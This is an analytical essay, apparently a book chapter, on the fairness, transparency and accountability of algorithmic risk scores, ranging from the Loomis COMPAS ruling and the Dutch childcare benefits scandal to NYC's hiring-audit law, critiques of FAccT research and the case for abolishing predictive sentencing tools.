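Eric Loomis's appeal tested how much disclosure a criminal defendant can demand. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his COMPAS score, along with other factors, when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Rosenberg (2016), who represented Loomis, argued that the software's secrecy prevented a defendant from challenging its scientific validity, and that the score unlawfully took gender into account.

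In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Loomis, holding that a judge may consider a COMPAS score within certain limits. The justices reasoned that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and the public records behind the score, even if he couldn't see how they were weighted. They also accepted that including gender made the score more accurate. But a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. A judge may use it to help divert a low-risk offender from prison, set the terms of probation, or consider whether someone can live safely under supervision, as long as the score isn't the deciding factor.

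The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to warn the judge in writing that the vendor has kept the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as riskier than it should. The reports also had to state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing. The court cited ProPublica's investigation, published less than two months earlier, according to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016).

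These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a score but no way to act on that doubt. A judge who reads that a score of 8 may be too high for minority defendants still doesn't know whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, then questioned both sides about how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe, since renamed equivant, summed up the ruling in the subtitle of its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* as "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

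Other courts have been less willing to accept secrecy. In 2017 a federal judge let Houston teachers go to trial over secret performance scores that the school district could use to dismiss them, because the teachers could not check the calculations. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the credit agency had used the data. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs that claim against the customer's right to an explanation. Wisconsin's justices could have asked for a similar review, which would have kept Northpointe's weights out of the public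 record.

### Appeal in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and reclaims the money from those who turn out not to qualify. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model, trained on past applications, to pick out new ones that might contain errors or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that nobody told them why the model had scored a family highly. Investigators also targeted families without using the model, by treating all the customers of a childcare agency as suspects. In one such case in 2014, the authority stopped payments to more than 200 families.

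The authority read the law as all or nothing. A missing signature or a small unpaid share of the fees could cost a family its whole benefit for the year, and many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also denied that parent an affordable payment plan.

Parents had the right to object and then to go to court, but for years this did most of them little good. Officials asked for more evidence without specifying what was missing, took far too long to answer objections, and withheld relevant documents from parents and judges. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing reading, so even a parent who proved that a mistake was trivial could lose.

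Journalists, a persistent lawyer and a few members of parliament brought the affair into the open. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed the courts and parliament as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. It had promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, and tens of thousands have since qualified for compensation. In 2021 the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and in 2022 the government opened a public register of its algorithms.

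Earlier disclosure would probably have exposed the use of nationality, but it would not have changed the repayment rule. Officials and judges applied that rule themselves, and it turned small errors into ruinous debts.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023. An employer who uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law binds employers and employment agencies but not the vendors, who usually hold the model and the training data.

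The auditor's main task is to calculate *impact ratios* by sex, race and the combination of the two. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the *four-fifths rule*. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

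For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The rest did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

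Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail this test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer has a reason to withhold a bad result, since a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reported less favorable results from a later and larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024, 53% of which contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure, which counted single ratios, because one audit can contain many. Some of the audits tested very little. An auditor may pool data from several employers who use the same tool, so an employer's published audit may include few or none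 of its own applicants. At least one auditor used applicant scores from a random number generator.

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose that in the example above, another 25 applicants had left the question about sex blank, and that all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/125, or 32%, and their impact ratio 0.64. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each group in the audits that disclosed the number of missing answers, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. But missing answers are unlikely to come from a single group, and when the researchers assumed that the missing answers followed the same pattern as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

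The city has done little to enforce the law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has testified that it isn't an expert in AI or discrimination and received no new resources for the task. The state comptroller reviewed the department's work up to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

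The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to look for violations before anyone complains, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits. This matters because few applicants know enough to complain. The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, another state review found in August 2026 (City & State, 2026). Enforcement may still increase. The department now has a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner with an early focus on algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

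### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further than New York's law by binding both the companies that build a system and the organisations that use it. It bans a few practices and applies its strictest remaining rules to "high-risk" systems, including many for hiring, credit, welfare benefits, policing and the courts.

The builder must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs, and design it so that a human can oversee and override it. The user must assign trained staff to oversee the system, keep the logs, and tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them. Public bodies, and some private users such as lenders, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision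 can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the outcome.

A builder can sometimes declare that its system isn't high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. But systems that profile individuals don't qualify for this exemption, which should prevent most makers of risk scores from exempting themselves as New York employers can. The Act is weaker on outside audits. For most of the listed uses, the builder checks its own compliance, and regulators can investigate afterwards.

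These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards were not ready, and in 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The duties will start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

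### Ethics washing and what scrutiny has changed

Critics use the term *ethics washing* for codes, boards and audits that improve a company's reputation or help it avoid regulation while changing little. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 against the EU's expert group on AI, of which he was a member. The group had drafted "red lines" that nobody should cross, and he said industry pressure had led it to drop the phrase. New York's audits offer more recent examples. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that credited its audit with ensuring that biases did not influence its screening, although the audit's public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

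Research on accountability has done little to prevent this. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that work on accountability mostly concerned self-governance. Most of it proposed technical auditing tools or industry standards, with little about regulation or enforcement. In the paper's survey of people connected with the conference, one respondent complained that industry had adopted technical methods in ways that amounted to "empty and detrimental solutionism".

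Defenders of scrutiny reply that it has changed companies' behavior. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers stopped using hiring tools because of Local Law 144, even though nobody was enforcing it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Whether hiring became fairer is unknown, because nobody published comparable figures for the human decisions that replaced the tools.

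Face analysis provides better evidence. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and published the error rates under the companies' names. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three companies' error rates for this group had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. The auditors could test these products without the companies' permission because they had their own photographs and knew the right answers. But someone who wants to test a hiring or welfare score usually has to ask its owner for the data.

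## The criticism that the safeguards centre dominant groups

In their audit of face analysis, Buolamwini and Gebru sorted photographs by sex and skin tone together, which gave darker-skinned women their own error rate. Separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would have hidden much of the problem. Critics of FATE research say researchers often miss such groups because they start from a *dominant position*, meaning they treat the circumstances of powerful groups or institutions as the norm.

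This criticism combines four independent claims that need different evidence. They concern the way fairness measures compare groups, the countries the research comes from, the power to decide what a tool predicts, and the money companies put into the field.

### Measuring one trait at a time

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that fairness research has inherited a weakness of American discrimination law, in which judges tended to consider one trait at a time. In a case the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described in 1989, five Black women sued General Motors, which laid off its newest workers first and had hired no Black women before 1964. The court saw no sex discrimination, because the company had hired white women before then, and refused to let the plaintiffs combine a claim about sex with one about race. Crenshaw coined the term *intersectionality* for the way such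 disadvantages interact.

Auditors of a risk score can make the same mistake. In this invented example, each of four groups contains 100 people who will not be rearrested, and the table shows how many of them the tool wrongly flags.

| | Men | Women | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| White | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% | |

The tool wrongly flags Black women four times as often as it flags Black men or white women, but an auditor who compares Black with white defendants, and then men with women, finds no gap.

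Hoffmann also objects to how researchers compare groups. They ask how far a disadvantaged group falls short of an advantaged one, but seldom ask how the advantaged group got its position. Equal error rates may not mean equal harm, because someone with money and time can more easily contest a wrong score.

The complaint about norms applies more to how people use the measures than to the mathematics. The formula for equal error rates privileges neither group, since swapping groups a and b leaves it unchanged. But if a court asks only whether the false positive rate for Black defendants has fallen to the white rate of 23%, it has accepted 23% as normal without considering whether that is too high for anyone.

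Counts of published papers support part of the claim, as they show that researchers concentrate on a few traits. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, classified 526 papers that FAccT and a similar conference, AIES, published between 2018 and 2021. Usually two people independently rated each paper after reading its abstract, introduction and closing sections. Of the 169 papers that named a group harmed by algorithms, 102 mentioned race and 89 gender, but only 14 mentioned age, six class and five disability. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, found a different imbalance in 189 papers on bias in AI systems, including language models, where about 80% dealt with gender and 30% with race or ethnicity. These figures don't show how often researchers combine traits.

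### Overlapping groups and small samples

Computer scientists have responded with fairness measures for overlapping groups. Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed one in 2017, in which one program searches for the subgroup that the tool treats worst and another adjusts the tool, over and over. Their rule for false positives is

α × β ≤ γ

Here α is the share of the whole population who belong to the subgroup and do not have the outcome, β is the gap between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate, and γ is a limit that somebody has to choose. If γ is 0.01, a subgroup with an α of 25% can have a gap of at most 4 percentage points. For a subgroup with an α of 1%, the gap can be as large as 100 points, so the rule gives it no protection.

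The rule is lenient towards small groups because nobody can measure their error rates reliably. Dividing Broward County's defendants by six racial categories, two sexes, four age bands and whether they had a disability would produce 96 groups. If the 3,963 people with no new arrest were spread evenly across these groups, each would contain about 41 of them. A measured false positive rate of 32% in such a group would be compatible with a true rate of anything from about 18% to 46%. Real groups would vary in size, and some would contain only a few people.

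New York City's hiring-audit rules similarly let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Statisticians can do better by using data from similar groups, for example by estimating the rate for Black women partly from the rates for Black men and white women. But this works best if the combination of race and gender has little effect beyond their separate effects, which Crenshaw denied. Interviews and case files may reveal more about a very small group, although they don't produce comparable rates.

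Better subgroup statistics would not satisfy Hoffmann, who takes intersectionality to concern how institutions create categories and rank the people in them. A program that tries every combination of traits does not address that. Hoffmann thinks Buolamwini and Gebru's paper comes closer, but even they aimed for more varied face data, which does not change how police use face recognition. Both researchers have made that point elsewhere. Hoffmann discusses only the United States and presents these limits as a starting point for further work, not "some fatal diagnosis".

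### Research from a few rich countries

The relevant groups also differ between countries. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 experts, including researchers and activists. Caste and religion matter a great deal in India, and a developer who checked an imported tool only for race and sex would miss both. The data can also be misleading. Several members of a household may share one phone, so its records don't describe any one person, and people without internet access may leave no records. Sambasivan and colleagues also found that developers seemed to apply lower standards to Indian users than to Western ones.

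In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac compare some practices in the AI industry, including such double standards, to colonialism, in which powerful countries extracted value from others and set the rules for them. One of their examples is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which tested election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, where data protection was weaker than in Britain. Another is the use of low-paid workers to label training data.

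*WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined how far FAccT's own research depends on data about people from a few countries. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Of 416 papers from 2018 to 2022, 128 used data about people from identifiable countries. Everyone studied came from Western countries in 108 of these 128 papers (84%), and from the United States in 63% of them. Nine papers relied entirely on people from non-Western countries.

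One reason is that researchers keep using the same data. Of the 128 papers, 70% used only existing data sets. The most popular were the Adult Income data from an American survey (23 papers), the COMPAS data from Broward (21) and a set of German credit records (13). Septiandri and colleagues recommend collecting data from under-represented populations. But in their sample, papers with newly collected data were only slightly less Western than the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also had to leave out data sets with no clear country, including some widely used collections of faces.

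The newest count, *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), covers authors instead of research subjects. Of 692 papers on AI bias, 48.7% had a first author based in the United States. The share was 58.3% in general fairness research, which supplies definitions and tests to the rest of the field, and 45.2% in health. The researchers searched mainly English-language databases, which probably exaggerates the imbalance, though they doubt that a wider search would reverse it.

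These studies show that the research is concentrated, but not that its methods fail elsewhere, and Shrestha and colleagues say that their data do not directly show such a failure. A better test would be to take a tool that passed its fairness checks in one country and repeat the checks in another, using groups that local people chose. Research on American defendants is an advantage for a court in Florida. The criticism is strongest when a government imports a tool, or a standard for judging one, from a country with different social divisions and records.

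### Who gets to ask the question

COMPAS predicts the behaviour of defendants. In *Studying Up* (2020), Chelsea Barabas and colleagues instead described a model that estimated the risk that a judge would violate the US Constitution by setting unaffordable bail without due process. The title comes from Laura Nader, who in 1972 urged her fellow anthropologists to study the powerful as well as the poor. Barabas and colleagues wanted people to notice that someone must choose whose behaviour to predict before anyone can ask whether the predictions are accurate or biased. The institution that owns the tool usually makes that choice, and it rarely chooses to predict the behaviour of its own staff.

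Birhane and colleagues found signs of this in the literature on COMPAS. Many of the papers they read used ProPublica's data to make predictions of rearrest fairer, but did not discuss why police arrest some people more than others or whether a better score would help the defendants. Of all 526 papers, 40% mentioned no effect on any person or group, and another 31% mentioned unequal effects only in passing. But the share that mentioned no effects fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021.

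Such ratings depend partly on the raters' view of what good research looks like. A proof about error rates could count as "abstract" in their scheme and still apply to every court that uses a score. The raters classed one project as "inadequate" that used predictions of rearrest to prepare social services for people in Los Angeles. They thought its developers, who worked with the city attorney's office, had given too little thought to how those people would experience the attention. Someone who supports social services as an alternative to jail might rate the same project highly.

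The claim about who asks the questions would be weaker if much fairness research examined powerful people and organisations. Some of it does, including ProPublica's investigation of a vendor's product, Jung and colleagues' study of police officers' decisions to frisk people, and Wright and colleagues' study of employers. But none of the counts described here is broken down by whose conduct the papers examine, so the share of such research is unknown.

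### A killing machine that passes the tests

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) turns this argument into a satire. An imaginary company, Logan-Nolan Industries, grinds up old people for food. Its software searches social media for people with few connections, picks out those who look older than 60, and sends drones to collect them. The researchers pose as consultants who make the system fair, accountable and transparent.

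The engineers start with fairness. The software selects white cis men (men whose gender matches their sex at birth) more often than anyone else, so they add data on another 3,000 people. The table gives some of the results.

| Share selected for killing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White cis men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| Asian-American cis women | 16.3% | 51.3% |
| African-American trans men | 2.3% | 53.2% |
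| White non-binary people | 1.1% | 41.2% |

The rates are now much closer, but only because the software selects more people from every other group.

For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and a customer service operator hears the objection. Relatives later receive the serial numbers of the food products and have 30 days to appeal. If they win, they can have another old person at a discount. For transparency, the drone reads out each factor in the decision, such as how many birthday cards the person received from relatives. The public can also try the model on a website, which gives the company more data.

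A single counterexample is enough to show that meeting these standards does not make a tool acceptable. Hardt and colleagues had already said that passing their own test does not prove a tool fair, so the satire applies better to companies that treat a favourable audit as permission to carry on. Keyes and colleagues briefly drop the satire in their discussion to object that the company is "making people into sausage" and that changes to the data cannot fix this.

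The satire does not show that the safeguards are useless when a tool has a defensible purpose. If a hospital used a score to allocate extra nursing care, equal error rates and a working appeals process would matter a good deal to patients. The satire also leaves out ethics, the "E" in FATE, under which someone could have questioned the system's purpose. It also relies on everyone agreeing that killing old people is wrong. People disagree about whether a court should detain someone to prevent a future crime, and the satire offers no way to settle that disagreement.

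### Company money

Large technology companies have supported FATE research from early on. Google sponsored all three FAccT conferences from 2018 to 2020, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored two, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020). Companies also employed some of the researchers who proposed definitions of fairness. Dwork was at Microsoft when she proposed individual fairness, and Hardt was at Google when he proposed equal error rates. In general fairness research, Google has the largest share of authors among the leading institutions, at 18.6%, but Shrestha and colleagues found that its share of first authors is 9.6%, behind two universities.

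Abdalla and Abdalla compare this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. They looked up the finances of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 49 who had published on AI ethics or fairness, 33 had disclosed enough to classify. Nineteen of these 33 (58%) had received research money directly from a large technology company, and 32 had some financial tie, which could be as slight as an old internship. But the share with direct funding was also 58% among all AI professors at these universities, which suggests that companies were funding AI research in general, not targeting ethicists. The comparison is also limited because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their intentions, while Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academics.

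Some evidence of interference comes from inside Google. According to leaked documents, the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. In December 2020, Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost that job in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Google had asked for the paper to be withdrawn or its employees' names removed, and it said Gebru had resigned. FAccT published the paper the next year and suspended Google's sponsorship. By 2026 the paper was the second most cited of the 692 that Shrestha and colleagues collected, so Google had not kept its argument out of the field.

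Less visible corporate influence is harder to establish. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) draws on medicine and public health, where people worry about conflicts of interest when companies pay for evaluations of their own products. In the survey by Laufer and colleagues, one respondent wrote that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". Others complained that the conference had become too critical and treated engineers with disdain. Only 60 of the 918 people invited took part, so the survey cannot show how common either view was.

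The most useful evidence would compare the conclusions of company-funded and independent papers on the same tools. If companies shape the field, the company-funded papers should recommend repairing tools more often and rejecting them less often. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) offers partial evidence from a neighbouring field. It found that one in five papers had an identifiable tie to industry, and that these papers had about twice the impact of independent work. Impact measures attention, so this finding does not show whether the papers' conclusions were more favourable to companies.

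FAccT publishes much criticism of itself, including the studies by Birhane, Septiandri and Young and their colleagues. FAccT says its CRAFT track now puts "critique, reflection, and power" at its core. In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, boyd (2026) reported that one paper at the 2026 conference urged people who want accountability to avoid "decoys" and look at the wealth and power behind AI. A field that companies fully controlled would be unlikely to publish such work, but companies can tolerate criticism at a conference as long as it doesn't affect what they sell.

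### Participation, reparation and the value of measurement

*Participatory design* involves the people affected by a tool in making it. In one project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that redistributes surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities, and a voting rule combined these models to decide where each donation should go. This addresses the complaint that owners set the question, at least when the participants broadly agree on the goal, which defendants and prosecutors often don't.

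Participation also has the geographical bias that its supporters hope to correct. Of the 131 projects mapped in *Voices in the Loop* (2026), 65 were in North America or Europe, 16 in Africa and 11 in Asia, although the map is not a representative sample. More fundamentally, organisers may invite people only after deciding to build the tool. Participants can then improve the design but cannot reject the tool, and their presence may make it look more legitimate. In *Terms of Inclusion*, Hoffmann argues that talk of inclusion can scatter opposition and reinforce unequal relationships in this way.

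Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang propose a more ambitious response, *algorithmic reparation* (2021). They reject neutrality as a goal and want algorithms to help undo past injustice. A lender might, for instance, favour applicants from neighbourhoods that banks once refused to serve. The idea resembles some accounts of *equity*. As *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) explains, these accounts acknowledge that historical injustice has left people with unequal opportunities. Algorithmic reparation also answers Hoffmann's complaint that fairness measures ignore how advantaged groups gained their advantages.

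Reparation requires someone to decide who is owed what, and in the United States an explicit preference by race would face serious legal obstacles. Reparation is also better suited to tools that distribute benefits than to tools that punish. A reparative version of COMPAS could give less weight to arrests in heavily policed neighbourhoods, but it would still rank people for detention. Davis and colleagues acknowledge this and would remove some systems altogether.

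Defenders of conventional fairness research reply that measurement made many of these harms visible. Birhane and colleagues themselves credit ProPublica's investigation and Buolamwini and Gebru's audit with exposing harm to particular groups. Critics who want more attention to caste or disability will often need more data on them, which companies tend not to collect. According to Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences*, most corporate legal and policy teams advise against gathering sensitive demographic data unless the law requires it. This caution protects privacy but can leave unequal treatment undetected. Yet people with reason to fear an institution may not want to tell it more about themselves, even for an audit that could help them.

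### Why the criticism does not settle the remedy

Suppose a county that uses COMPAS responded to all four claims by publishing error rates for overlapping groups, testing the tool on local data, paying for independent research, and giving people who had been in prison a majority on the board that chose what to predict. The tool might be much better, but the county would still be ranking people for detention, and someone who thinks no court should do that would have no reason to change their mind. If the board could also vote to scrap the tool, its decision would depend on what its members thought of ranking people for detention.

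The criticism can also be correct about a tool that few people would want to abolish. For example, an American company might develop a score that helps a hospital offer extra care, but test it for fairness only by comparing men with women. That would be a good reason to test the score on more groups, but not to stop offering the care.

An argument for abolition therefore also needs the premise that the institution itself does harm and that better predictions would help it do more harm. Barabas and Ruha Benjamin (*Race After Technology*) defend versions of this premise. An argument for better safeguards needs the premise that the institution has a legitimate task and would perform it worse without the tool. Knowing who designed or funded the fairness measures does not establish either premise.

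## The case for abolishing predictive tools

In *Abolish!*, Schwerzmann accepts that COMPAS errs unevenly and that its secrecy is a problem, but would abolish even a fair and fully public version, because Schwerzmann objects to sentencing people on predictions at all. The three arguments for this position concern the person sentenced, the data that sentencing produces, and the purpose of courts. Other scholars and campaigners want to end the use of predictive tools in bail, policing, welfare and border control, often for different reasons.

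### Judging a future nobody has lived

Courts normally punish people for what they have done. Schwerzmann's first argument is that when a judge adds prison time because of a risk score, the sentence also punishes the defendant for an offence they have not committed and may never commit. The software collects a lot of information about the defendant's past, including things outside their control, such as crime in the family. But it bases its prediction on what similar people in its records went on to do, and the judge then treats that prediction as if it had already come true.

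Schwerzmann finds the same mistake in Northpointe's guide, which states that the risk scales separate offenders who "will and will not recidivate". If 60% of people with a certain score reoffend, 40% do not, and nobody can tell in advance who will be in which group. Schwerzmann borrows an idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls data incompressible if the shortest program that reproduces them is as long as the data. Schwerzmann thinks a life is incompressible in a similar way, so any formula short enough to be useful leaves out what makes that life the person's own. But justice, as Schwerzmann defines it following the philosopher Jacques Derrida, always concerns a particular person in a unique situation.

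Formulas that leave out a great deal can still be useful, for example in insurance. Schwerzmann objects only to basing judicial decisions on statistics, not to statistics as such. The argument therefore depends on the moral premise that the state may punish people only for what they have done, which many people believe without ever having heard of COMPAS.

The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin (2021) rejects that premise in part. He would let the offence set a range of deserved sentences, and have an expert parole board use risk assessments to help choose the length within that range. If a burglary deserved two to four years, a low-risk burglar might leave after two and a high-risk one after four, and neither would serve more than the crime deserved. Schwerzmann's argument still counts against the high-risk burglar's extra two years, since the only reason for them is a crime that hasn't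 happened. Slobogin could reply that four years was the deserved sentence and the low-risk burglar received a reduction. Which description is right depends on whether the starting point is two years or four, and a deserved range doesn't specify one.

### Whether the argument condemns judges too

Even without a risk score, a judge who adds a year to a sentence because they expect the defendant to reoffend is punishing a crime that hasn't happened, and is judging the defendant by comparison with other people. If a state banned risk scores and changed nothing else, judges would keep guessing, and researchers would find it harder to check their guesses.

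The best answer is to accept this point. Schwerzmann wants to abolish risk management along with the tools, so a state that dropped COMPAS but still told its judges to sentence for dangerousness would have made only one of the two changes. Schwerzmann also sees a difference between a judge and a score. Sending someone to prison on a 60% chance of reoffending is a decision, because arithmetic can't determine the percentage at which prison should begin. A score can hide that decision by making the sentence look like the result of a calculation. The difference is real but smaller than it seems, since judges don't always disclose their hunches either.

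Abolishing predictive tools would keep some people in prison who now go home because of a low score, unless sentences became shorter for everyone. Courts and parole boards use low scores to keep people out of prison or release them early. These decisions depend on a future the person has not yet lived as much as decisions to imprison people with high scores do. Schwerzmann's objection explicitly covers probation and parole.

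The argument is even harder to apply to bail, because before a trial there is no proven act to punish and every reason for detention concerns the future. Applied strictly, it would require releasing every defendant. Most opponents of pretrial tools would still let a court detain someone on specific evidence, such as a threat to a named witness or a plane ticket bought the day after the arrest. This is also a prediction, but it is based on something the defendant did. The defendant can rebut it, for example by showing that the ticket was for a wedding, but can't rebut the fact that other people with similar records were rearrested.

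### The errors that detention hides

For the second argument, Schwerzmann imagines two men. Y has a high score and goes to prison. He may be one of the many people with high scores who would not have reoffended, but nobody can find out while he is in prison, so his case never enters the data as a mistake. Z has a low score, gets probation and reoffends. His case is recorded as a mistake, and correcting for it makes later predictions harsher. Schwerzmann expects that, over many rounds, the wrongly high scores will disappear from the data, the wrongly low ones will make the tool harsher, and fewer and fewer people will count as safe.

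Computer scientists call the first half of this the problem of *selective labels*, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Whether the second half follows depends on what the builders do with people like Y when they retrain the tool.

In this invented example, a court releases 600 of 1,000 defendants before trial and detains 400. It detains everyone in the tool's high-risk group and half of the middle group. The "true rate" is the share of each group that police would rearrest if the court released everyone in it. In practice, nobody knows this rate. The last two columns give the rates a retrained tool would learn.

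| Group | Released | Detained | True rate | Detained people counted as reoffenders | Detained people left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Middle | 200 | 200 | 30% | 65% | 30% |
| High | 0 | 200 | 60% | 100% | No data |

Police rearrest 100 of the 600 people released, 40 from the low group and 60 from the middle group. Of the 400 people detained, 180 would have been rearrested if released and 220 would not. The court can find out about its 100 mistaken releases but not its 220 needless detentions.

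If the builders count everyone in detention as a reoffender, the middle group appears to contain 260 reoffenders (the 60 rearrested and the 200 detained) out of 400, or 65%. A court that detains anyone with an estimated risk above 50% will now detain the whole middle group. As in the spiral that Schwerzmann describes, it will hold 600 of the next 1,000 similar defendants instead of 400, even though they are no more dangerous than before.

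If the builders leave the detained people out, they estimate the middle group's rearrest rate from the 200 people released. Sixty of these were rearrested, so the estimate is 30%, which is correct, and the scores don't get harsher. This assumes the court chose whom to release from that group more or less at random. If the judges released the safer half, using facts missing from the data, the released people might have a rate of 20% and the detained people 40%. The retrained tool would then estimate 20% for the whole group and become too lenient.

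The court released no one in the high group, however, so if their true rate were 35% instead of 60%, retraining would not reveal the error. The error would persist, but it would not grow.

A third way to handle the data is to take the records at face value. Someone in jail usually has no new arrest on record, so a careless builder who did this would give the high group a rate of 0%, making it look like the safest.

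Builders of pretrial tools usually train them on people whom courts released, so Schwerzmann's spiral is not typical. At sentencing, the gap in the data also tends to close over time, because most prisoners are eventually released and researchers can then follow them. Statisticians can fill some of the remaining gap when courts assign cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and how those people behave helps statisticians estimate how the strict judge's detainees would have behaved if released.

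But two parts of the argument still hold. First, the only mistakes officials can see are releases that went wrong. If they respond to these, they may lower the threshold for detention even if nobody retrains the tool. Second, detention can change the people detained. *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) cites studies in which pretrial detention increased convictions and reoffending and made it harder to find work. If a stay in jail raised the high group's later rearrest rate from 60% to 70%, the old tool would appear from the new data to have underestimated their risk. Leaving out people who are still detained would not prevent this. This effect of detention supports the claim that decisions make predictions come true better than Y and Z do.

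### Justice as risk management

Schwerzmann's third argument is that each time judges sentence on a score, they reaffirm the idea that courts exist to control the level of risk in the population, rather than to repay wrongs or reform people. Schwerzmann draws on Michel Foucault's concept of *biopolitics*, the way states since the nineteenth century have managed the births, deaths and health of whole populations. Foucault thought such states let unwanted groups die by exposing them to danger. Applying this to American sentencing, Schwerzmann argues that courts keep society stable by exposing poor Black and Brown people to the present dangers of prison, in order to guard against crimes that may never happen.

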